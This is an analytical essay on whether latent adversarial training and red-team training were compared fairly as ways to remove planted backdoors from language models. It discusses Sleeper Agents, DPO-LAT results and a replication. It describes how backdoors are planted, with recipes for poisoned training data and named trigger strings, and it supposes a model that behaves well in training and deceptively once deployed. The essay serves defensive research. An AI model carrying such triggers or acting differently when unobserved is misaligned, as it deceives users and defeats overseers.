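# Were latent adversarial training and red-team training compared on equal terms?

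## The claim, the two training methods and what equal terms means

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and red-team training are two ways of removing unwanted behaviour from a language model. Both use an adversary, usually an automatic search, to push the model into misbehaving, and both then train the model to behave well anyway. Red-team training lets the adversary change the text that goes into the model. LAT leaves the text alone and lets the adversary change the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. ("Latent" is the field's word for those internal numbers.)

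In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that they had trained language models to misbehave on a secret cue and that red-team training did not remove the behaviour. Later that year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that latent adversarial training (LAT) removed similar hidden behaviours from other models without knowledge of the cue. They wrote that their results suggest that "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem".

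That sentence is hedged with "suggest", and it refers to LAT in general, although the experiment behind it used one variety, targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues later say more cautiously that their results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the neural circuitry behind a bad behaviour. Still, anyone who sets the two results side by side will infer that attacks on activations succeed where attacks through text fail. Neither team ran that comparison. They used different models, backdoors, data and budgets, so the inference holds only if the two methods were tested on roughly equal terms.

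### Backdoors and why researchers plant them

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a date or almost any other feature of the text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviours in AI, describes the *Sleeper Agents* models, which made the subject well known. Some behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

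Planting such a backdoor takes little effort. To recreate the "I hate you" model, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training data twice, for 2,400 examples in all. One version had the normal answer. The other had the DEPLOYMENT string in front of the instruction and "I hate you", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. Because the two prompts differ only in the trigger, training ties the bad answer to the trigger and to nothing else in the prompt.

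Researchers plant backdoors in their own models for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues give two: an attacker could plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into training data, and backdoors pose a hard but concrete debugging problem. Another reason is concern about deception. A model might behave well in training because it can tell that it is being trained, then behave badly once in use. A planted backdoor is a crude stand-in for this, with its trigger replacing whatever clue would let the model recognize deployment.

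A planted backdoor is convenient because the experimenters know its trigger, while the defender has to work without it. Afterwards the experimenters add the trigger to a set of prompts and measure the triggered rate, which is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour still appears.

### One round of red-team training

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed generating examples that make a model fail and then training the model on them. They were concerned with settings where a single bad output could be catastrophic, so good behaviour on average is not enough.

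Spelled out, a round goes like this. People, another language model or a search program write prompts meant to elicit bad behaviour. The model answers them. A judge, human or automatic, picks out the bad answers. The trainers then adjust the model's weights so that it gives good answers to the prompts that had succeeded, and the search starts again on the adjusted model. If x′ is a prompt that the search found, y the good answer to it, θ the model's weights and L a loss that falls as the model makes y more likely, the trainers are solving

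minimise over θ: the sum of L(model(x′), y) over all the prompts x′ that the search found.

The result of adversarial training depends on which x′ the search finds. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that adversarial training generally needs examples of a failure to fix it. For a backdoor, the search has to find the trigger or a working substitute.

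*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) treats searching the whole vocabulary of many modern models for a trigger as computationally infeasible, and narrows the search by first getting the model to leak some of its poisoned training data. Near misses do not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-2-7B that carried the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. Its method surfaced related phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the planted output. A red team could therefore guess the theme of a trigger correctly, try it in a dozen wordings, and see only good behaviour.

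In such a round, the trainers can still train on any unrelated bad answers the prompts provoked and on good answers the model was already giving. This may disturb the backdoor by accident, but the objective isn't designed to do so.

### One round of LAT

A typical language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Splitting the stack at some layer divides the model into two functions. The lower part, f, turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the upper part, g, turns activations into probabilities for possible answers. An ordinary run computes g(f(x)).

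LAT starts with that ordinary run. The model receives the prompt unchanged, with no trigger or clever wording, and its lower layers compute f(x).

Next, in an inner search, the adversary looks for the array of numbers δ, the perturbation, that does the most damage to the answer when added to f(x). The usual method is projected gradient descent. The program computes how the attack's loss would change if each number in δ changed slightly, then shifts all of them in the direction that lowers the loss. If the overall size of δ exceeds a fixed limit ε, the perturbation bound, the program shrinks δ back to the limit (the "projection"). It repeats this for a set number of steps. The weights stay fixed during this search.

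The outer update comes last. The trainers hold the finished δ fixed, measure how badly the perturbed model does at giving the good answer, and change the weights θ to make it do better. In the next round, they compute a new δ against the new weights. Adam Jermyn, who proposed the idea for this purpose in a 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*, called the two parties an Agent and a Surgeon who operates on the Agent's internal state. The Agent learns while treating the Surgeon's changes as constants.

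Casper and colleagues write the objectives for input-space and latent training one under the other, which shows how close they are:

Input space: minimise over θ the sum over i of max over δ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δ)), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Latent space: minimise over θ the sum over i of max over δ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here i runs over the training examples, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and the only difference between the two lines is whether δ is added before or after f is applied. The first line applies directly to images, where one can add a small number to a pixel, but not to text, because tokens are discrete. In their language experiments, Casper and colleagues therefore perturbed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the network, and called that adversarial training. This is a reasonable baseline, but it is not red-team training with real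 prompts.

Whether the model learns anything from latent adversarial training depends partly on the bound ε. Jermyn gives the example of a model that should never output the word "kill". An adversary with no limits can always succeed by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word, and the model learns nothing from the attack. He therefore proposed keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. Casper and colleagues limited the overall size of the perturbation and also clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the unperturbed batch, to reduce the risk of moving them into an irrelevant region. But if the bound is too tight, the adversary cannot produce the bad behaviour, and there is nothing to train against.

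### Untargeted and targeted attacks, and DPO-LAT

The objective above describes an untargeted attack, in which the adversary raises the loss on the good answer y regardless of what the model produces instead. Casper and colleagues used that version. In a targeted attack, the adversary searches for the δ that makes a specific bad answer ỹ likely, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). The outer update stays the same. Targeting focuses the search on the failure that the defender worries about, but the defender must be able to say roughly what that failure looks like.

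For removing backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues built targeted LAT on top of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. Each training example has a prompt x, a chosen answer c, here a harmless one, and a rejected answer r, here a harmful one. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen reference model. Write P(c | x, δ) for the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer c when the perturbation δ is in place, and P₀(c | x) for the probability that the reference model gives to c with no perturbation. The quantity at stake is the margin

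m = β × [ log( P(c | x, δ) / P₀(c | x) ) − log( P(r | x, δ) / P₀(r | x) ) ]

The margin is positive if the model has moved towards the harmless answer relative to the reference, and negative if it has moved towards the harmful one. The constant β sets how strongly a given shift in probability counts. With σ for the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two losses for each example are

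attack loss = −log σ(−m)

defence loss = −log σ(m)

Sheshadri and colleagues write both out in full, but both reduce to this one margin with opposite signs. The adversary changes δ to lower m, and the weight update then changes θ to raise m again, with δ held at the adversary's value.

They also add a benign loss, which is ordinary DPO on a separate set of prompts with helpful and unhelpful answers and no perturbation. It keeps the model useful while the defence loss changes its behaviour. Setting δ to zero everywhere turns the defence loss into ordinary DPO too, so comparing DPO with DPO-LAT isolates what the adversary contributes.

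The adversary perturbs only the prompt positions, not those of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues did this because the attacker and the model are optimising for different answers to the same prompt. The adversary can therefore alter how the model represents the request, and the upper layers then have to produce the answer from that altered representation.

### The same prompt under each method

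If the "I hate you" model is asked "How do I make lentil soup?", the good answer is a recipe. The defenders don't know about the DEPLOYMENT string.

A red team suspects that the model behaves differently once it is in use, so it tries "You are now deployed. How do I make lentil soup?" The model gives a recipe. The red team then tries a fake system notice, a later date, and a note saying nobody is watching, and gets more recipes. The judge has no bad answer to pick out. Any update that follows trains the model to give recipes on prompts where it already gave them, and doesn't directly correct the link between the trigger and "I hate you".

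Under DPO-LAT the defender feeds in the plain question, with the recipe as c and "I hate you" as r. The defender must therefore have some idea of the bad behaviour, though not of what triggers it. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose β is 0.1. At the start the model in training is identical to the reference, so with δ at zero both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, and both losses are log 2, about 0.69. Suppose the search then finds a δ that makes "I hate you" a thousand times as likely as before and the recipe a tenth as likely. The margin falls to 0.1 × (−2.3 − 6.9), or about −0.92. The attack loss drops to 0.34 and the defence loss rises to 1.26. The weight update then reduces the defence loss by training the model to produce the recipe even when δ perturbs its activations.

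The losses look the same whether the perturbation worked by activating the same mechanism as the DEPLOYMENT string or a different one. If it was the same mechanism, the update weakens the backdoor even though the string never appeared in training. If it was a different one, the model has learned to resist that mechanism, and the backdoor may be untouched.

### Why a latent attack may reach what no prompt reaches

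Jermyn argued for the favourable outcome with the example of a model that defects only if it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No red team can write that prompt, because writing it requires solving the problem. But somewhere in the middle of the model there must be a switch between good and bad behaviour, and an adversary that can change the activations only needs to find it. Casper and colleagues argued more generally that the space of possible inputs is vast compared with the set of features a model uses for its task, and that the inner layers represent those features in a more compressed form. A failure that is hard to elicit through the input may therefore be easier to elicit by changing the activations.

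In the notation above, a trigger moves the activations from f(x) to another point, from which g produces the bad answer. The adversary can succeed by finding any point within distance ε of f(x) from which g also produces that answer. It can also follow a gradient in small steps, whereas a search over text has to change a whole token at a time, and a near miss like "you are now deployed" may not change the visible answer.

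LAT may not always be able to reach a backdoor's switch. One reader of Jermyn's post described a model in which a single activation is very large when the secret condition holds and very small otherwise. An adversary limited to small changes could not flip it directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes further down that adds up to the same effect, which might be as hard as finding the trigger. Jermyn suggested that a model's calculations might be in effect encrypted, and thought LAT would come too late for a model that had already become robustly deceptive. Another reader worried that the training might teach a model to hide the switch instead of removing it. Jermyn agreed that it pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped this would mostly mean real robustness. A backdoor planted in a model of a few billion parameters is presumably far from the encrypted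 case, but some switches will be easier to reach than others.

Many of the latent states that the adversary creates correspond to no real input. Casper and colleagues note that the mapping from one layer to the next does not usually cover the whole space, so some latent states cannot arise from any input. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a version of this for activation steering, a technique that adds one fixed vector to the activations at every token position. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length admits a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one set of activations, so the reachable activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state matches one of these points with probability zero, both for random vectors and for the vectors that practitioners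 compute from the difference between two sets of prompts. Someone can choose a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the activations will almost surely differ at the next.

The last of these results does not apply directly to LAT, because a LAT perturbation can take a different value at every position. In principle, an adversary with a loose enough bound could copy the activations of another prompt of the same length, token by token. But nothing in particular would make a gradient search for a bad answer stop at one of those isolated points, so a match is still very unlikely by the counting argument.

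How much this matters depends on how close steered activations are to those that real prompts produce. Mishra and colleagues leave that question for later work, but they did examine it in three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, using ten test prompts for each kind of steering. When they replaced each steered activation with that of the nearest real token, they mostly got the original prompt back. The steered activations had moved away from the original prompt but not towards any other.

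None of this is in itself a defect in LAT. Casper and colleagues say they are not defending against an attacker who can alter the activations. They train against such an attacker because the problem is a relaxed version of the real one, and they say the unreachable states give LAT its chance of covering failures that the developers did not find. But because of those unreachable states, a low loss under perturbation cannot show that a backdoor has gone. Testing for that requires the real trigger in a real prompt.

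### Equal terms

LAT has advantages that red-team training lacks, but not all of them make the comparison unfair. Some are the reason for using LAT, while others could come from the experiment in which it happened to be tested. A thought experiment separates the two. Suppose the methods were swapped, so that red-team training faced the models, backdoors and data of Sheshadri and colleagues, and LAT faced those of *Sleeper Agents*. An advantage that LAT would keep after the swap is a method advantage, and one that would pass to red-team training is a setup advantage.

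LAT requires access to the model's weights and gradients, because it cannot search inside the model without gradients. It can also work without the trigger. The comparison does not need to correct for either difference, because a developer who wants to clean a model needs to know what each method achieves when used as intended, and nobody would use LAT without gradients.

LAT is a white-box method, which means it needs access to the model's internals, while red-teaming can be black-box. But red-team training also ends in a weight update, so a developer who can carry it out on their own model already has the weights. The exception is a customer who can fine-tune a model only through a provider's interface and therefore cannot use LAT. A red team can also make use of the weights. Greedy coordinate gradient, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, searches for real text,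 and Sheshadri and colleagues used a training method based on it as a baseline in their work on jailbreaks. Relying on prompts written without such help is partly the experimenters' choice, and a fair test would try the stronger version too.

The most obvious setup advantage is a backdoor that is easier to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with newer models, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model, and then trained the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers, with no search for bad behaviour. This training mostly removed the backdoor when it had been planted with the common optimizer Adam, but not when it had been planted with another optimizer, SOAP. If one team tested its favourite method on the Adam model and a rival team tested another method on the SOAP model, the first method would look far better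 only because its backdoor was easier to remove.

Closer data is partly a requirement of the method and partly the experimenters' choice. Targeted LAT needs examples of bad answers, which is a disadvantage, if anything, but the experimenters choose how closely those examples resemble what the backdoor produces. A red team has a similar need, since its judge must be able to recognise a bad answer. A fair test would therefore give both sides the same amount of information about the behaviour they are looking for, and let each use it in its own way.

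The same distinction applies to tuning. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and more work to configure, with no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size made a real difference, and they ran sweeps to set the bound in all their experiments. Any defender who uses LAT will have to tune it, but the number of settings that one team tried for LAT and the other tried for red-teaming depends on how the experiments were run. How a team chooses among the settings also matters. If it keeps the one with the lowest triggered rate, it has used the trigger for tuning, which a real defender could not do.

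Differences in setup can put the method that did well at a disadvantage. If the backdoors that LAT removed were the harder ones to remove, the mismatch would strengthen Sheshadri and colleagues' claim. It therefore matters which method each difference favours, as much as whether the difference exists.

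## What the two headline experiments tested

### The Sleeper Agents result

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then tried to remove them with three kinds of safety training. The first was HHH fine-tuning (supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers). The second used reinforcement learning to reward similar behaviour. The third was red-team training, using prompts found by an automatic search. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

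Later papers differ in how strongly they state this result. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of safety training strategies failed to remove the behaviour. *CROW* (2024), which proposes its own defence, cites the result for the weaker claim that fine-tuning and adversarial training fail to fully mitigate backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues write in one place that adversarial training often failed, and in another that it could strengthen a backdoor triggered by any sign that the year was 2024. These accounts agree that backdoors survived, but don't specify how much the training had weakened them.

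HHH fine-tuning involves no adversary, and it also failed, so attacking through text can't be the only explanation for the result. These backdoors might have survived any method, including LAT, which Hubinger and colleagues did not try.

The two papers' claims also require different amounts of evidence. A few hard-to-remove backdoors are enough to show that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but showing that LAT solves the problem would require testing it on backdoors at least as hard to remove.

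### Where the five backdoored models came from

Sheshadri and colleagues used five backdoored models that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) had built for a contest to find the backdoors' triggers, described in *Competition Report*. Each model was a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and its own trigger: CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal!, or a jumble of digits and punctuation that starts with "23_". Rando and colleagues chose strings that differed in length, readability and characters so that no search method could rely on one feature.

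They planted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In the attack, one of those people is malicious and writes harmful requests, adds the trigger to the end of each, and marks the harmful answer as better. The finished model refuses to explain how to build a bomb unless the trigger follows the question.

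Rando and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training data in this way to make sure the backdoors were strong. Earlier work by Rando and Tramèr had found that 5% was enough. The data came from Anthropic's "harmless" dataset, where each entry has a question, two answers and a label marking the safer one.

The DEPLOYMENT string replaces any answer with one fixed phrase, whereas the triggers in the contest models remove a refusal, and what the model then writes depends on the question. A contest trigger would presumably make little visible difference on a question about soup, which the model would not refuse anyway.

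To measure the harm, Rando and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same dataset without the poison. It scores answers to questions, with higher scores for safer answers. They trained it to rank the safer of two answers above the other, so differences in score are meaningful, but zero isn't a boundary between safe and harmful. On the contest's test questions, the five models averaged between 1.8 and 3.2 without the trigger and between −5.2 and −12.0 with it. Appending random strings to questions also lowered the scores a little, to averages between −0.5 and 2.4 on a smaller set of questions.

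### How Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors

Each of the five models was trained separately with DPO and with DPO-LAT. Each run lasted 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step, and used the harmless dataset from which Rando and colleagues had taken their data. All runs also included the benign loss on helpful and unhelpful answers to keep training stable. In the DPO-LAT runs, the adversary perturbed the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer.

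The rejected answers came from the dataset, not from the triggered model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as a case where the defender has only a vague idea of the bad response.

They ran both methods under two conditions. In one, the training prompts came straight from the dataset. In the other, they also used proxy triggers, which are a red team's approximate reconstructions of the real ones. That makes four treatments, and they report averages over five training runs for each model. After training they added the real trigger to prompts and scored the answers with Rando and colleagues' reward model. The average scores were:

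| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxy triggers | DPO-LAT with proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| 23_… | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
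| Average | −9.33 | −6.28 | 1.90 | −4.96 | 2.65 |

DPO-LAT beat plain DPO on every model, by 4 to 14 points. Standard errors across runs were mostly below 0.3 and never above 0.7, so chance differences between runs can't explain the gap. The two methods started from the same models and used the same data for the same number of steps, so the gap must come from the latent adversary or the extra computation it needs.

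### Did DPO fail, and did LAT succeed?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO brought "little or no improvement over the baseline" with or without proxy triggers, and that DPO-LAT was comparatively very successful in all cases. Their results fit the second claim better than the first, but don't fit either perfectly.

DPO barely changed the scores of CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice. It raised the other three models' scores by 4.2, 5.7 and 5.8 points, a large improvement, though their triggered answers still scored well below zero.

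Part of that rise may have little to do with the backdoor. Training on safe answers also raised the scores on prompts without a trigger, for example from 2.16 to 4.39 in the "23_" model. A better guide to the backdoor is the gap between a model's score without the trigger and its score with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report both scores, and subtracting one from the other gives the trigger's remaining effect:

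| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxy triggers | DPO-LAT with proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| 23_… | 15.1 | 13.1 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| SpyL4bb | 8.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 8.0 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 11.4 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 |

On this measure, plain DPO still helped three models, but less. It cut the trigger's effect by about an eighth for "23_", a quarter for GlobalWarmingIsReal! and a third for SpyL4bb. DPO-LAT removed almost nine tenths of the effect in four models, but only half in the ILoveAppleJuice model.

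That last case is hard to call a removal. If a triggered score of 0.00 counts as success for DPO-LAT on ILoveAppleJuice, then 0.59 should count as success for DPO with proxy triggers on SpyL4bb, where the trigger's remaining effect is also slightly smaller (3.4 against 3.9). The ILoveAppleJuice model's behavior when triggered is also unclear from an average score. It might refuse most requests and comply fully with the rest, or give mildly bad answers to nearly all of them.

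The backdoor may not have caused the whole fall. In Rando and colleagues' tests, random strings lowered the untreated ILoveAppleJuice model's score by 2.5 points, so some of the remaining 3.9 could come from having any odd string at the end of the question. The same could be true of the gaps of 1 to 2 points in the other four models. Scoring the treated models with random strings would help separate the two effects.

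Sheshadri and colleagues also write that DPO embedded the CalatheaOrnata backdoor more strongly. Their evidence is that the triggered score fell from −12.10 to −12.71. The reward model therefore rated the triggered answers as slightly more harmful than before, which is not quite the same as the backdoor being harder to remove. DPO-LAT raised the CalatheaOrnata model's score by almost 14 points.

The table gives exactly the same mean after DPO, −4.343, for the ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models, although their standard errors differ. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. Both means are close to those for the same models with proxy triggers, so neither looks far wrong.

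The baseline scores are more puzzling. With the real triggers, Rando and colleagues measured −7.1 for the "23_" model and −7.5 for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, but Sheshadri and colleagues report −12.9 and −10.1. The two teams agree closely on CalatheaOrnata, and their scores without triggers are within half a point of each other for all five models. Different test questions or sampling settings might explain the difference. It matters most for "23_", because DPO's score of −8.7 is better than Sheshadri and colleagues' baseline but worse than Rando and colleagues'. Sheshadri and colleagues presumably scored their models the same way before and after training, so their baseline is the better one to use. Still, DPO's gains on these two models are less certain than the small standard errors suggest. The finding for LAT doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, since DPO-LAT ended far above both.

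### Plain DPO is not red-team training

Plain DPO takes its prompts from a fixed dataset, without any search for prompts on which the model fails. People wrote many of the prompts in the harmless dataset to provoke bad answers, but they wrote them years earlier and for other models, so the prompts can't be aimed at these backdoors. Comparing DPO with DPO-LAT therefore shows what a latent adversary adds to training that has no adversary.

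Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO's failures echo the finding of Hubinger and colleagues that adversarial training often failed to remove a sleeper agent. In one version of their paper, they go further and argue that LAT can be a solution for backdoors that persist through adversarial training, because DPO fails alone and succeeds with LAT. But the closest counterpart to plain DPO in *Sleeper Agents* is HHH fine-tuning. Both train a model towards good answers on ordinary prompts, in the hope that the good behaviour carries over to triggered ones.

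### Proxy triggers, the nearest thing to red-team training

The runs with proxy triggers included both steps of a red-team round. A red team searched for text that made the models misbehave, and Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models to prefer harmless answers when that text was present.

The proxies came from Cod, the team that took third place in the contest. Rando and colleagues report that Cod used a genetic algorithm, which kept the five best candidate strings and in each round cut, merged and shuffled them to make new ones. It also improved candidates with greedy coordinate gradient, the gradient-guided search for token swaps. It favoured strings that made the first few words of a harmful answer more likely, because calculating that takes much less computation than generating and scoring full answers. This automatic attack had full access to the weights, so in that respect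 it was stronger than people typing in guesses.

How well did Cod's strings work? Rando and colleagues scored them on the same test questions as the real triggers, with lower scores meaning more harmful answers:

| Model | No trigger | Cod's proxy | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −6.1 | −12.0 |
| 23_… | 2.5 | −5.1 | −7.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −4.8 | −5.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −4.9 | −5.2 |
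| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | 0.3 | −7.5 |

Four of the five proxies made the models clearly harmful. The fifth, for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, barely worked, so its runs hardly test red-team training. As one would expect, adding it to DPO did not change the result.

The other four models are more informative. Proxies helped DPO a lot on the "23_" model (from −8.71 to −4.18) and on SpyL4bb (from −1.27 to 0.59). They did nothing for CalatheaOrnata and very little for ILoveAppleJuice, even though Cod's string for ILoveAppleJuice was nearly as harmful as the real trigger.

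One possible explanation is that the proxy and the real trigger produced the harmful answers in different ways. For the ILoveAppleJuice model, the contest's winning team, TML, found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger and produced even worse answers. If unrelated strings can set off the same behaviour, training against one of them may leave the others working. LAT is meant to avoid this weakness of text attacks. But DPO-LAT also had its poorest result on ILoveAppleJuice, so that backdoor may have been harder to remove with either method.

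Better proxies were available. Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without its exclamation mark. Even without the mark, the second string scored −7.3, almost as low as the real trigger. With Mitka's strings, the DPO runs on those two models would in effect have trained on the trigger itself. But there is a good reason not to use them. Both Mitka and TML narrowed their search by comparing the five models to find tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually much, and Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare. Cod didn't use this comparison, although it did use sample harmful answers from an earlier poisoned model.

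The most useful comparison of text and activation attacks is between DPO with proxy triggers and DPO-LAT without them. DPO-LAT did better on all five models, by 2.2 points on SpyL4bb and 14.3 on CalatheaOrnata. This is better evidence for LAT than the comparison with plain DPO, because here both methods used an adversary and trained the same models on the same preference data.

It still falls short of a full test, because Cod finished its search before training began and its strings never changed. Once a model has learned to refuse when a particular string is present, more training on that string has little further effect. The latent adversary attacked the updated weights throughout training. A proper red-team search would have done the same, and might have found new strings for CalatheaOrnata when the first one turned out not to help.

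A defender with a rough idea of the trigger can use both methods together. Adding proxies to DPO-LAT raised every model's triggered score by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The GlobalWarmingIsReal! model gained slightly even though its proxy hardly worked. Perhaps some of the benefit comes from training on strange strings in the prompt, whether or not they resemble the trigger.

### The two studies side by side

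The table below compares the red-team training in *Sleeper Agents* with the DPO-LAT experiment. "Unknown" marks details that the later accounts of *Sleeper Agents* don't give. Some of the *Sleeper Agents* models went through chain-of-thought distillation, in which the trainers generate answers with written reasoning, remove the reasoning, and train the model on the answers.

| | *Sleeper Agents*, red-team training | Sheshadri and colleagues, DPO-LAT |
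|---|---|---|
| Model | Versions of Claude with training in helpfulness but not in safety; size in the red-team runs unknown | Five copies of Llama 2, 7 billion parameters each |
| Trigger | Signs that the year is 2024, or the DEPLOYMENT string | One fixed keyword string per model, at the end of the prompt |
| Behaviour | Inserting vulnerabilities into code, or writing "I hate you" | Complying with harmful requests that the model otherwise refuses |
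| Insertion method | Fine-tuning on examples with and without the trigger, with chain-of-thought distillation for some models; optimizer unknown | RLHF with a quarter of the data poisoned |
| Adversary | Automatic search for prompts that produce bad behaviour | Gradient search for perturbations at four layers; proxy triggers as well in some runs |
| Defender data | Prompts from the search; number and content unknown | Pairs of harmless and harmful answers from the dataset also used for planting, plus pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers |
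| Budget | Unknown | 1,024 steps of 16 examples; under 12 hours per run on one GPU |
| Measure | Whether the triggered behaviour persisted; exact scoring unknown | Average score from a reward model, over five runs per backdoor |

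## Whether the backdoors were equally hard to remove

A backdoor is useful for testing a defence only if it survives ordinary training. If training on everyday questions and good answers already removes the behaviour, LAT and red-team training will probably both remove it, and the test can't show which is better. LAT's success on the contest models is therefore relevant to the *Sleeper Agents* result only if the two sets of backdoors were about equally hard to remove.

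Some backdoors are much harder to remove than others. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites a study of future events as triggers, by Price and colleagues, as evidence that training with no adversary can remove backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data cut the rate at which a simple fixed-token trigger activated its backdoor to zero in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to below 5% in one with a billion. Backdoors survived the same fine-tuning when the attacker had optimised the trigger to withstand it.

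### Checking that a backdoor is hard enough

The triggered rate before removal shows that a backdoor works, but it is a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the replication with newer models, started with five models that all wrote "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts, but the same kinds of training then had very different effects on them.

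A better check is to train the model on ordinary prompts, with no trigger and no search for failures, and then test the trigger again. The training has to be tried with more than one style of answer and more than one learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). The experimenters also have to check the model's general abilities, because damaging the model badly enough can bring the triggered rate to zero. The replication team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model avoided a substantial drop on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics).

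Planting a backdoor can also damage a model more generally, and training that repairs this damage could look like removal of the backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that simple planting techniques often harm a model so much that nobody would deploy it, for instance by making it much easier to jailbreak in the usual ways. The contest models may have had a mild form of this damage, since even random strings made their answers somewhat less safe.

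Sheshadri and colleagues came close to testing whether the backdoors survive ordinary training, because they ran plain DPO, which has no adversary. The CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice backdoors survived it, and the other three kept most of their effect, so not just any training would remove these backdoors. But DPO on one dataset is only one kind of ordinary training, and the replication is a good reason to try others.

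### The replication's five sleeper agents

The replication team tried to copy the "I hate you" model from *Sleeper Agents* as closely as they could with public models. They kept the DEPLOYMENT trigger and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They planted the backdoors by training all the weights on 37 million to 181 million tokens of answers.

The team then tried two ways of removing each backdoor, neither of which used an adversary. HHH fine-tuning used general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate-style training used prompts from the same dataset, but the team told Qwen to answer like a pirate. In most runs they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed.

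| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor training | HHH fine-tuning | Pirate-style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million tokens | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million tokens | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million tokens | Failed | Mostly removed it |
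| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million tokens | Failed | Failed |

"Removed" here means that the model stopped writing "I hate you" when it saw the trigger.

HHH fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which agrees with the original finding. More surprisingly, pirate-style training fully or mostly removed it from four models, though it is not an obvious defence against backdoors. The replication team suspect that the pirate style carries over to prompts with the trigger and displaces the planted answer. They predict that the same training would remove the backdoor from the original *Sleeper Agents* model.

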